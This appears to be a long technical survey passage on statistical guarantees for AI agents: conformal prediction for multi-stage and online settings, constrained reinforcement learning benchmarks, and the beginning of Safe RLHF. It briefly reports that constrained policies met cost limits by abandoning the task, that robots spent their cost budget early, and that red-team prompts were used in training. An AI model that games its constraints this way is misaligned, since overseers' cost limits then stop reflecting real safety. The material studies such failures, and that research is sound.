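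### What pairs of stages leave undetermined

Even perfect knowledge of every pair of stages is not enough to determine the risk of a pipeline with three or more stages. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* proves this with two hypothetical pipelines.

| Stages that miss in the same run | Share of runs, pipeline A | Share of runs, pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
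| None | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
| All three | 4% | 27% |

Within each row, every choice of stages is equally likely. In both pipelines, each stage misses in 50% of runs and each pair misses together in 27%, so every pairwise correlation is 0.08. Yet the chance of at least one miss is 73% in A and 96% in B. It would be 87.5% if the stages were independent with the same miss rates, so the pairwise correlations don't show whether dependence raises or lowers this chance.

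The same ambiguity arises at more realistic rates. If each of three stages misses in 5% of runs and each pair misses together in 2%, the risk of at least one miss can be anywhere from 9% to 11%, depending on how often all three miss together. A company with a 10% limit could not tell whether it met it, even if it audited every pair of stages. The spanning-tree bound gives 11%, the lowest upper bound that this information allows.

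A high correlation between two stages' misses can also come from how the company defined the labels, whatever the models have learned. Suppose each bank account belongs to one supplier, and the supplier set always includes the owner of every account in the account set. Whenever the supplier set misses the correct supplier, the account set must also miss the correct account. The chance that at least one of the two stages misses is therefore the account stage's miss rate.

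The experiments with this audit method covered only two-stage pipelines, where the only pair of stages contains all the information about dependence. They did not test the spanning-tree bound on longer chains, which are its main use.

### Data needs and growth with length

The sets grow faster if later steps miss in runs where earlier steps did not. The table assumes a 10% failure rate for the whole run and the same distribution of scores at every step. Each percentage is the quantile of a single step's scores at which the threshold is set.

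| Steps | Union bound | Maximum score, independent steps | Maximum score, identical scores at every step | Fewest calibration cases per step, union bound | Fewest calibration runs, maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 96.7% | 96.5% | 90% | 29 | 9 |
| 20 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 90% | 199 | 9 |
| 50 | 99.80% | 99.79% | 90% | 499 | 9 |

For independent steps, the maximum-score method has almost the same threshold as the union bound, so its sets grow almost as fast. It has a larger advantage when the same runs are hard at every step. Nine runs are the minimum, and coverage still varies widely with so few.

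The methods also differ in what they cover and in the records they require.

| Method | Data | Event covered | Effect of more stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | Labelled cases for each stage, which may come from different runs | Right answer in every set | Each stage's failure rate shrinks to α/K |
| Union bound with pooled answers, as in TRAQ | Labelled cases for each stage, plus separate data if the split is tuned | Right answer in the final pooled set | Branches multiply and the pool grows |
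| Maximum score | Every stage's score on the same labelled runs | Right answer in every set | The threshold rises if new stages bring new misses |
| Audit with a spanning tree | Records of misses for linked pairs of stages | Risk of any miss in the existing chain is below a certified bound | Sets stay the same, but the certified risk usually rises |

Labelling whole runs takes more work than labelling separate steps. Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 scenarios took about four hours for multi-step tasks and an hour and a half for single-step ones. For 200 runs of 20 steps, people would have to identify the right action 4,000 times while keeping each run on a correct path. If the agent asks for help whenever a set contains several options, longer runs also mean more interruptions, because there are more steps at which it might ask and the higher threshold makes a question more likely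 at each one.

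## Proofs for changing data and for agents that alter it

The coverage proofs for single stages and for whole runs assume exchangeability, which can fail for an agent in three ways. Users and tools change, for example when a software update alters what a database query returns. Steps within a run depend on one another, so a blurred scan that causes an error at step 2 may well cause another at step 5. The agent's own actions also determine what it sees next, so an agent that starts opening unfamiliar attachments will meet them more often than they occur in its calibration set.

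Calibrating on the largest score in each run handles dependence between steps, provided that whole runs are exchangeable. It does not help if the runs change over time or if the agent selects its own data.

### Weights for a known shift

Suppose the company calibrated on 90 invoices from regular suppliers and 10 from new ones. It then expands, and half of its invoices now come from new suppliers. If the model is worse at identifying those, the old threshold is too low.

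Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a change by weighting each calibration case:

w(x) = frequency of input x in use / frequency of input x in calibration

The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a new supplier and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a regular one, so the 100 weights add up to 100. If the next invoice comes from a new supplier, its weight of 5 brings the total to 105. Its true score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. For a 90% target, the threshold is the smallest score such that the cases at or below it have a combined weight of at least 94.5, which is 90% of 105. If all weights are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

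The proof uses the ranking argument, except that some scores are more likely than others to belong to the new invoice. After the expansion, a score from a new supplier is nine times as likely to belong to it as a score from a regular supplier, and the weights reflect this ratio.

Coverage is then at least 1 − α if three conditions hold. The company must know the weights, at least up to a common factor. Every kind of input that occurs in use must have had some chance of occurring in calibration. Only the distribution of inputs may change, while the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. If a fraudster takes over a supplier's email account, an invoice that looks the same as before may have a different right answer, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

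Large weights leave few effective calibration cases. In the example, ten invoices hold half of the total weight, so the threshold depends heavily on ten scores. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which gives 36 for these 100 invoices. If 95% of invoices came from new suppliers, it would give only 11. The next invoice from a new supplier would also hold 8.7% of the total weight. A 95% target would then be out of reach, and the set would list every supplier on file.

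Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the average under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because weighting reduced the effective sample size. They had created the shift, so they knew the exact weights. A company would have to estimate them, for example from many new invoices without confirmed suppliers.

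### A bound for an unknown shift

Often nobody knows how the data have changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the coverage that the company can lose in that case. The company chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case without looking at the data, usually giving older cases less weight. The new case has a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

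1 − α − Σ wᵢ · TVᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the scores in their actual order and their distribution after the new case and case i are swapped. It is 0 if the swap doesn't change the distribution and close to 1 if the swap could almost always be detected from the scores. In the proof, one calibration case is drawn at random according to the weights and swapped with the new case. If no swap changes the distribution, the ranking argument applies unchanged. Otherwise, swapping case i can change the probability of coverage by at most TVᵢ.

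The bound holds however the cases depend on one another. If they are independent, TVᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the distribution drifts by 0.0001 with each invoice, and the company calibrates on the last 1,000 invoices. The table compares equal weights with weights that shrink by a fixed factor for each step back in time.

| Weight of the invoice k places back | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective calibration cases |
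|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 0.99ᵏ | 2 points | about 200 |
| 0.9ᵏ | 0.2 points | about 19 |

With the factor of 0.9, the calibration weights add up to only 9, so the new case holds 10% of the total. A 95% target would again produce sets that list every supplier. Barber and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where all calibration weights are zero, the method loses no coverage but produces useless sets.

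Changes in the data affect coverage only if they change the scores. For example, if suppliers redesign their logos and the model ignores logos, coverage stays the same. The bound also applies to ordinary conformal prediction, where all weights are 1. This helps explain why the method often works on data that are only roughly exchangeable. If the data are exchangeable, the fixed weights do not reduce coverage.

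The company cannot calculate its own loss from this formula because it doesn't know the distances. Barber and colleagues write that a rough idea of the change, such as gradual drift, is probably enough to choose sensible weights. But a rough idea doesn't give the company a number it could promise to an auditor. The bound also doesn't help after an abrupt change, when every past case differs greatly from the new one.

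### Correcting after each hit or miss

If the company learns after each case whether the set contained the right answer, it can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed failure rate α with a working rate αₜ, which determines the threshold at round t. After each round, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger or leaves it the same. A hit raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

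The proof follows from the fact that αₜ cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next round must be a hit and αₜ rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next round must be a miss and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the total change in αₜ is γ times the gap between the expected and actual number of misses. Dividing by γT gives

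|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the bound is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0181 after 10,000. For a 10% target, up to 28.1% of the first 1,000 sets could therefore miss, and up to 11.8% of the first 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of data, including one an attacker has chosen.

A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets less stable.

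| Step size γ | Bound after 1,000 rounds | Bound after 10,000 rounds | Misses in a row that take αₜ from 0.1 to below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Above 1, so uninformative | 0.18 | 223 |
| 0.005 | 0.181 | 0.0181 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.0019 | 3 |

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments because it kept αₜ fairly stable while still letting it respond to change. In a test on daily stock prices, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that independent misses would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

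The guarantee covers the average over past rounds, not the next action. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee. A procedure that lists every supplier for nine out of every ten invoices and none for the tenth has 90% coverage in the long run, but none of its sets is useful. The misses may also fall on the largest payments. An attacker who waits until the sets are small can exploit one bad round while barely changing the average.

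The method also needs feedback on correctness after every round. Forecasting provides this automatically because the true value eventually becomes known. Gao, Wang and Yu use the method in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* to forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents. Their intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases and then narrowed again. An invoice agent gets no such automatic feedback. If the company learns of misses only through complaints, and half of the misses draw no complaint, the recorded miss rate will tend towards 10% while the true rate tends towards 20%.

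### Steps that shrink over time

A fixed step size causes trouble even when nothing changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study a version that adjusts the threshold q directly:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + ηₜ(errₜ − α)

They prove that if the step ηₜ is constant, the probability that the next set contains the right answer reaches both 0 and 1 infinitely often, even for independent data from a single source and a fixed model. This happens because random streaks of misses are eventually long enough to push the threshold so high that every answer qualifies, and streaks of hits are eventually long enough to push it so low that almost none does.

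Shrinking steps prevent this. The threshold can reach the right value from any starting point if the steps add up to infinity, and its random fluctuations die out if the squares of the steps have a finite sum. Steps proportional to t^(−0.6) meet both conditions. The threshold then settles at the correct value if the data are independent and come from one source, the model is fixed, its scores are continuous, and only one threshold gives the target coverage. The coverage of each new set therefore approaches 1 − α, which is much closer to what a company wants to know before its next payment.

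For arbitrary data, the long-run guarantee survives in a weaker form. If scores lie between 0 and B and the steps never increase, the gap between actual and target coverage is at most

(B + η₁) / (η_T · T).

With B = 1 and ηₜ = t^(−0.6), the bound is 0.13 after 1,000 rounds and 0.05 after 10,000. A constant step of 0.05 gives 0.021 and 0.0021. With small steps, the threshold also adapts slowly to a sudden change. By round 10,000 the step is about 0.004, so raising the threshold by 0.2 takes at least 56 misses. The company can reset the step to a larger value when it suspects a change. A version of the theorem allows this, but each reset loosens the bound.

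Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two versions on electricity demand in Australia and on a shuffled set of photographs. With both versions, average coverage since the start soon reached 90%. The chance of covering the next case swung widely with the fixed step but stayed near 90% with the shrinking one. Average coverage over any 1,000 recent rounds was nevertheless steadier with the fixed step, because it followed a cluster of chance misses with sets that were far too large. A company that monitored only this recent average would therefore choose the fixed step, which is the worse method.

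### A guarantee at every moment

Some contracts limit the failure rate at all times, not just on average over the year. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider an organisation that runs and continues to train its own language model. An automatic verifier marks each output as a pass or a failure, and the system releases an output only if its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. The limit α applies to the share of released outputs that fail, which corresponds to harm per executed action.

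The method runs a separate test for each of 15 candidate thresholds. Each test works like a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the threshold is safe. For every output that the threshold would release, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 − λ(F − α),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the bet λ depends only on earlier rounds. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the money by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55, so one failure wipes out the gains from about 12 passes.

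If the threshold is unsafe, the failure rate is at least α and the bets are fair at best, so the money is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The company can therefore check the total after every round without raising the risk of a false alarm or a false approval. Repeated checks would raise that risk in an ordinary test.

Khosravi and Huo allow for 15 tests by requiring the gambler to have more money before they approve a threshold. For δ = 5%, the gambler needs 600 dollars, which takes 132 passes in a row at the bet above. The system uses the highest approved threshold and releases nothing until it has one. Approval takes longer when the true failure rate is close to the limit, and halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the time.

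With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released outputs stays below α plus an allowance at all times. The allowance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of outputs released, so the guarantee is weak when N is small. The theorem does not specify two of the constants in the allowance.

The proof does not need exchangeability, but it has other conditions:

- The system must fix the model and its scores for each round before it sees that round's result.
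- The failure rate must not fall as the threshold rises.
- The highest safe threshold must not drop while an approval is in force, because the basic version never withdraws one.

The last condition is doubtful for a model in training. In a live experiment with eight rounds of training, Khosravi and Huo's estimate of the highest safe threshold dropped three times. They offer a variant that restarts all the tests on a fixed schedule. After each restart, it takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds to approve a threshold again.

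The verifier must also check outputs that the system withholds, since otherwise a higher threshold could never be approved. This takes little effort if the check is arithmetic but a lot if a clerk does it. Checking a random tenth of the outputs keeps the guarantee but can make approval take ten times as long. In every version, the limit covers only failures that the verifier detects.

Khosravi and Huo report no violations in any of three sets of tests. The first used 480 streams of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields. At the limits they highlight, the system released between 29% and 72% of outputs, depending on the field. The second used 100 streams from five live runs, in which four models continued to train during the test. These streams came from only 10,300 outputs, which the researchers replayed in shuffled order. Shuffling removes some of the change over time that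 the method is meant to withstand.

The third set had 160 streams in deliberately unfavourable orders, across 16 settings. In 9 settings the system released nothing, so it could not have broken the limit. The abstract nevertheless describes the method as valid and "non-refusing" in every setting. The other 7 settings are better evidence because the system released outputs and stayed within the limit.

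### When the agent chooses its own data

Suppose the invoice agent chooses which archived invoices a clerk labels. It picks those that are hardest for it, learns from the labels and picks again. Each choice depends on all the earlier labels, so the data are not exchangeable, and a single set of weights cannot describe the shift.

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) solved the problem for one round, in which a model learns from a data set and then proposes new inputs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to any number of rounds and, in principle, to any joint distribution with a probability density.

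Their argument starts with all n + 1 cases in a bag, without any record of their order. The chance that case i came last is

total probability of the orders that end with i / total probability of all orders.

Under exchangeability, this chance is 1/(n + 1) for every case. In general it differs from case to case, and using these chances as weights restores coverage of at least 1 − α. But the formula requires the probability of every possible order of the data, and there are (n + 1)! orders, which is about 3.6 million for 9 calibration cases and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 20. The company would also need to know the joint distribution of the data, which conformal prediction normally doesn't require.

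The problem becomes easier if the agent's choices change only the inputs, while the relation between an input and its right answer stays fixed. The probability of each order of the data is then the product of the agent's probability of choosing each input, given the earlier data, and the probability of each right answer, given its input. The right-answer probabilities are the same in every order, so they cancel. Only the agent's choice probabilities remain, and its software can calculate those.

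Computing exact weights takes on the order of 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations with 32 initial cases and ten choices by the agent. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the terms for the last few choices. Keeping the last three reduces the number of calculations to about 69,000. The coverage proof requires exact weights, so only experiments support this approximation.

In simulated protein design and in tasks where a model selected its own training examples, the shortcut kept coverage at or above the target over up to 70 choices. Coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method, and also with adaptive conformal inference in the tasks where the researchers tested it. But some of the new method's prediction intervals were infinitely wide because the agent had moved too far from its calibration data. Limiting how strongly the agent could favour particular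 inputs kept the intervals finite.

The agent that picks archived invoices fits this theory, because its software controls every choice of input. If an agent instead emails a supplier and acts on the reply, its next input depends partly on the probabilities of the supplier's possible replies. Those probabilities are unknown and do not cancel, so the theory does not apply.

The policy must also be independent of the prediction sets. The 2024 guarantee covers the actions of a fixed policy, but it no longer holds if the company uses the sets to choose the policy. *Conformal Policy Control*, a later paper by Prinster and colleagues, explains this problem and addresses it.

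## Experiments on simulated robots: are cost limits kept?

Researchers usually test constrained training on a simulated robot that has to reach goals in a cluttered arena. Each step on which the robot touches something it should avoid adds 1 to the run's cost. They plot the average cost and average reward per run as training proceeds, and compare the cost with a fixed limit.

Safety Gym is a well-known set of such tests, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its three robots are a point that turns and slides on a flat surface, a car, and a four-legged walker called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of goals. The obstacles are hazard zones on the ground, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changes with every run, so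 the robot cannot memorise a safe route. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit in the study was 25, without discounting, so the robot could on average do something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps.

### CPO's own experiments in 2017

Achiam and colleagues had used simpler tasks when they introduced CPO. In one, a robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a central strip. In the other, it collected apples among bombs. The robots were a point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, and the cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. The researchers trained five policies for each point task and ten for each of the others, each with a different random seed.

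The experiments compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of trust region. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it close. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or undershot it on the way. In the task where an ant robot runs in a circle, the Lagrangian method kept the cost roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, at around the 350th round. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in the point tasks but could reduce the reward substantially.

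Fixed penalties did worse. For the ant on the circle, a penalty weight of 1 produced policies with a very high cost, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

All but one of the main comparisons plot a stricter cost that includes a predicted chance of entering an unsafe state. Achiam and colleagues also measured the original cost. Without the prediction, CPO exceeded the limit slightly, and adding the prediction removed almost all of the excess.

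### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Two years later, tests in Safety Gym gave the opposite result. Ray and colleagues tested CPO and two Lagrangian methods on 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty, with three seeds for each. The Lagrangian methods were versions of TRPO, on which CPO is based, and PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations, on a scale where PPO without a cost limit scores 1.

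| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the cost limit | Cost throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Suppose PPO without a limit has a cost of 100 on a task, 75 over the limit. CPO's excess of 0.59 would then mean a cost of about 69, and TRPO-Lagrangian's excess of 0.02 would mean a cost of about 26. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), called Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Achiam was an author of both the 2017 and the 2019 papers.

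The Lagrangian policies stayed near the limit but lost most of the reward. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially nothing and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5% of PPO's reward, so these policies complied mainly by not doing the task. CPO's Doggo policies earned 55% of PPO's reward, but their excess cost was slightly larger than PPO's. Ordinary PPO could teach Doggo to walk, and Lagrangian methods could solve some of the point tasks, but no constrained method could teach Doggo to do its tasks while staying near the limit.

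Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than those of 2017. They did not isolate which approximation was at fault, but CPO's recovery step narrows the possibilities. When no update meets the limit, this step lowers the predicted cost. The point and car policies trained for about 330 rounds, so if the cost is still far above the limit at the end, either the true cost did not fall as predicted or the line search kept rejecting the steps.

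A Lagrangian method also makes approximation errors, but its multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost exceeds the limit, however wrong the earlier predictions were. CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so past violations don't accumulate in it.

The comparison was not entirely even, because Ray and colleagues left out CPO's predictor of unsafe states. They also warn that their hand-tuned settings may not show any algorithm at its best. The missing predictor probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since CPO nearly kept its limits without it in 2017, though on easier tasks.

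These overruns do not contradict CPO's theorem, which allows a large excess at common settings and does not cover the program's approximations. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the practical algorithm stays close to its limit. In the experiments, it did so on the 2017 tasks but not on most of Safety Gym.

### Newer methods on the same limit

Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark, has similar navigation tasks and adds others in which a robot must run as fast as it can but incurs a cost for breaking a speed limit. The OmniSafe library provides implementations of CPO and competing algorithms, so different studies can use the same code for their comparisons. Most studies still set the cost limit at 25.

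*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) compared its new method with eight constrained methods from OmniSafe. Several, including PCPO, earned more reward but broke the limit. PCPO is a descendant of CPO that first takes a step to increase reward and then moves the policy back towards the permitted region. The new method has a setting that controls how strongly it rewards the policy for staying below the limit. At 0.5, the method kept the limit in the speed tasks. At 0.1, it frequently broke the limit in the navigation tasks but earned much more reward. The limit was set to 25 in both cases, so setting a limit was not enough to enforce it.

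*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) gives numerical results for nine methods on eight tasks. The paper's own method extends Lagrangian training. When a learned estimate of the policy's cost is over the limit, the algorithm samples actions close to the policy's own, looks for one with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards it. This extra training term has its own multiplier, which, unlike an ordinary one, does not fall when the policy becomes safe, so the term can return at full strength if the policy drifts back over the limit.

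The table compares three of the methods at a cost limit of 25, with five seeds each. TD3-Lagrangian is a Lagrangian version of TD3, a standard algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. SAC-SGPC applies the new method to SAC, another such algorithm. Each cell shows average reward, then average cost.

| Task | CPO | TD3-Lagrangian | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2,369 / 35.2 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
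| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,802 / 30.4 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,105 / 61.1 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,520 / 44.9 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,393 / 1.7 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
| Point, goals | 7.1 / 19.4 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| Car, goals | 12.1 / 29.6 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| Point, buttons | 12.0 / 31.1 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

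CPO's average cost is over the limit in six of the eight tasks, TD3-Lagrangian's in three and SAC-SGPC's in none. SAC-SGPC also has the highest reward in six tasks, so a lower cost does not generally mean a lower reward in these tasks.

The comparison puts CPO at a disadvantage, because it discards its data after every round. Training lasted 1 million steps for the first four tasks and 3 million for the rest, while Safety Gym had allowed at least 10 million. Liu and colleagues point out that CPO was still improving on several tasks when training stopped. The results compare the methods after the same amount of experience, which matters if experience is hard to collect, but they don't show what CPO would eventually achieve.

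Lower limits are harder to keep. Liu and colleagues also tested four of the tasks with a limit of 5. Their four Lagrangian baselines exceeded this limit in 12 of 16 combinations of method and task, compared with 6 of 16 when the limit was 25. The worst result was from TD3-Lagrangian, which had an average cost of 390 with the hopper. Both versions of the new method stayed within 5 on all four tasks.

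Scores from different papers can be hard to compare even when the tasks have the same name. Moghimi and Ávila Pires note that some studies change the simulator's time step or switch off random layouts, which can greatly alter the achievable reward and cost. They also found that one optional setting in OmniSafe improved some baselines on the button and box-pushing tasks, so a baseline's score depends partly on how carefully the researchers tuned it.

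### Violations during training

The final policy can be safe even if training was not. Many benchmark studies report only the final policy's reward and cost, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of training steps. For runs of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25 per run, the cost rate should be at most 0.025.

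Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to stay near the limit throughout training, but in Safety Gym its cost rate was about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian methods. It had no advantage over them either during training or in the final result.

In the cost rate, runs with few unsafe steps can offset runs with many. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but prefer the measure because it counts every unsafe step.

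Even at the permitted cost rate of 0.025, training a simulated car for 10 million steps involves 250,000 unsafe steps, and training Doggo for 100 million involves 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues explain that algorithms of this type need a steady supply of unsafe events because they learn only from recent experience. They suggest storing old experience or learning a model of the environment. SAC and TD3 store old experience, which is one reason later studies could train with 1 to 3 million steps.

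### Average cost and single runs

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested each of their methods on 5,000 runs per task, 1,000 for each of five trained policies, to see how often single runs exceed the cost limit. In the car's easier goal task, an ordinary Lagrangian version of their agent had an average cost of 19.2, below the limit of 25. But 29% of its runs exceeded the limit, and those runs had an average cost of 48.

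The same version was less reliable across other tasks. Its average cost exceeded 25 in eight of 12 navigation tasks with the point and car, though by less than 5 in seven of those eight. The version that penalises only cost above the budget stayed below 25 on average in all 12, but often earned considerably less reward. In the car's harder goal task, the share of runs over budget fell from 46% to 21%, but the reward fell from 21.1 to 12.5.

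Runs occasionally exceed the budget by a large amount. In one of the circle tasks, a variant that limited only average cost had an average cost of 4.5, but about 1 run in 500 exceeded the budget, and those runs had an average cost of 300. CPO's results in Liu and colleagues' car task show a similar pattern, with an average cost of 29.6 and a standard deviation of 108.5 over 500 test runs. Since costs cannot be negative, this average and standard deviation imply that at least one run had a cost above 400.

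The same algorithm can also succeed with one seed and fail with another. For the half-cheetah, Liu and colleagues report that SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 195.3 with a standard deviation of 389.3. Four policies with no cost and a fifth that broke the speed limit on about 98% of its steps would give almost exactly these figures, and none of the five would be close to the average. The reward figures also fit this explanation if the fifth policy earned about six times as much as each of the others.

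A company that trains one policy and deploys it needs to know how often training fails, and three or five seeds are too few to estimate this well. If all five policies in a test keep the cost limit, the true failure rate of training could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. If there are only three policies and all keep the limit, it could be as high as 63%.

### Harms that the counter misses

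The same arithmetic limits what these tests can show about rare harm. SAC-SGPC had an average cost of 0.0 on the half-cheetah over 500 test runs. Even if none of those runs contained a violation, up to 0.6% of future runs by the same five policies could contain one. That rate may be acceptable when a violation means breaking a speed limit, but not when it could kill somebody.

Safety Gym does not count every harm as a cost. In the easier goal task, the arena contains a vase, but hitting it adds no cost, so a policy could knock it over in every run and still record a cost of zero. By default, each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, whether the robot brushes against a vase or drives into a pillar at full speed. A total cost of 20 could therefore come from light touches or hard collisions.

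A policy may also use up its permitted cost in a way that the designers did not intend. In the speed tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires saw their trained robots run too fast at the start, use up the permitted cost quickly and then slow down to a safe speed. This satisfies a limit on the total cost of a run, but it would still be a concern if a working robot sped at the start of every shift.

Critics of constrained training argue that people can specify a cost function as badly as a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements, as well as rewards. They also expect costs to transfer better between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is doing, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. They present this as a conjecture, and their experiments do not test it, since the simulator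 calculates every cost from a fixed formula.

All these results come from simulation. Safety Gym was inspired by practical problems in robotics but was not meant to simulate them exactly. Its hazard zones, for example, are circles on the ground with no physical effect. The test layouts are new, but they come from the same random generator as the training layouts. They therefore test whether a policy keeps its limit when familiar objects are rearranged, but not when tyres are worn, sensors are faulty or people step into its path.

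### The case for making mistakes in simulation

Violations during training arguably don't matter in a simulator, where a car can hit a vase 250,000 times without hurting anyone. A company that trains entirely in simulation can ignore them and judge only the finished policy. CPO's guarantee of staying near the limit in every round then has little value, and a Lagrangian method that swings widely before it settles may be the better choice. The invoice agent could likewise practise on copies of old invoices with a simulated bank.

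Ray and colleagues accept that unsafe exploration is usually no concern in a simulator, but they argue that simulators will not always be good enough, particularly for systems that deal with people or operate in very complex surroundings. It is easy to simulate a bank, but much harder to simulate a supplier who argues, makes mistakes or tries to deceive the agent. They expect developers to train such systems in the real world, where every unsafe step during training could harm somebody. Researchers could first use simulated tests to find out that an algorithm does not keep its limits, without putting anyone at risk.

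## Experiments on language models trained under constraints

Safety Gym computes every cost with a fixed formula, but researchers who train language models under a cost limit usually use a learned model of harm instead.

### Text generation as a constrained decision process

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes text generation as a CMDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The language model is the policy, and one complete response is a trajectory. In a conversation with several turns, the state also includes the user's replies, which the policy does not control.

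In practice, one model scores the finished response for helpfulness and another scores it for harm, although each token could in principle have its own reward and cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assigns both scores to the last token. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the average harm score over prompts and responses. Training also penalises the policy's KL divergence from the original model.

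### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally starts with people choosing the better of two responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost limit to this procedure. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often on helpfulness (69.0%) and harmlessness (66.5%) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

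The harm labels train a cost model C such that

P(response A is more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B))

P(response A is harmful) = σ(C(A)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful. A cost of 2 means an 88% probability of harm, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead and trained the policy with a Lagrangian method. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set.

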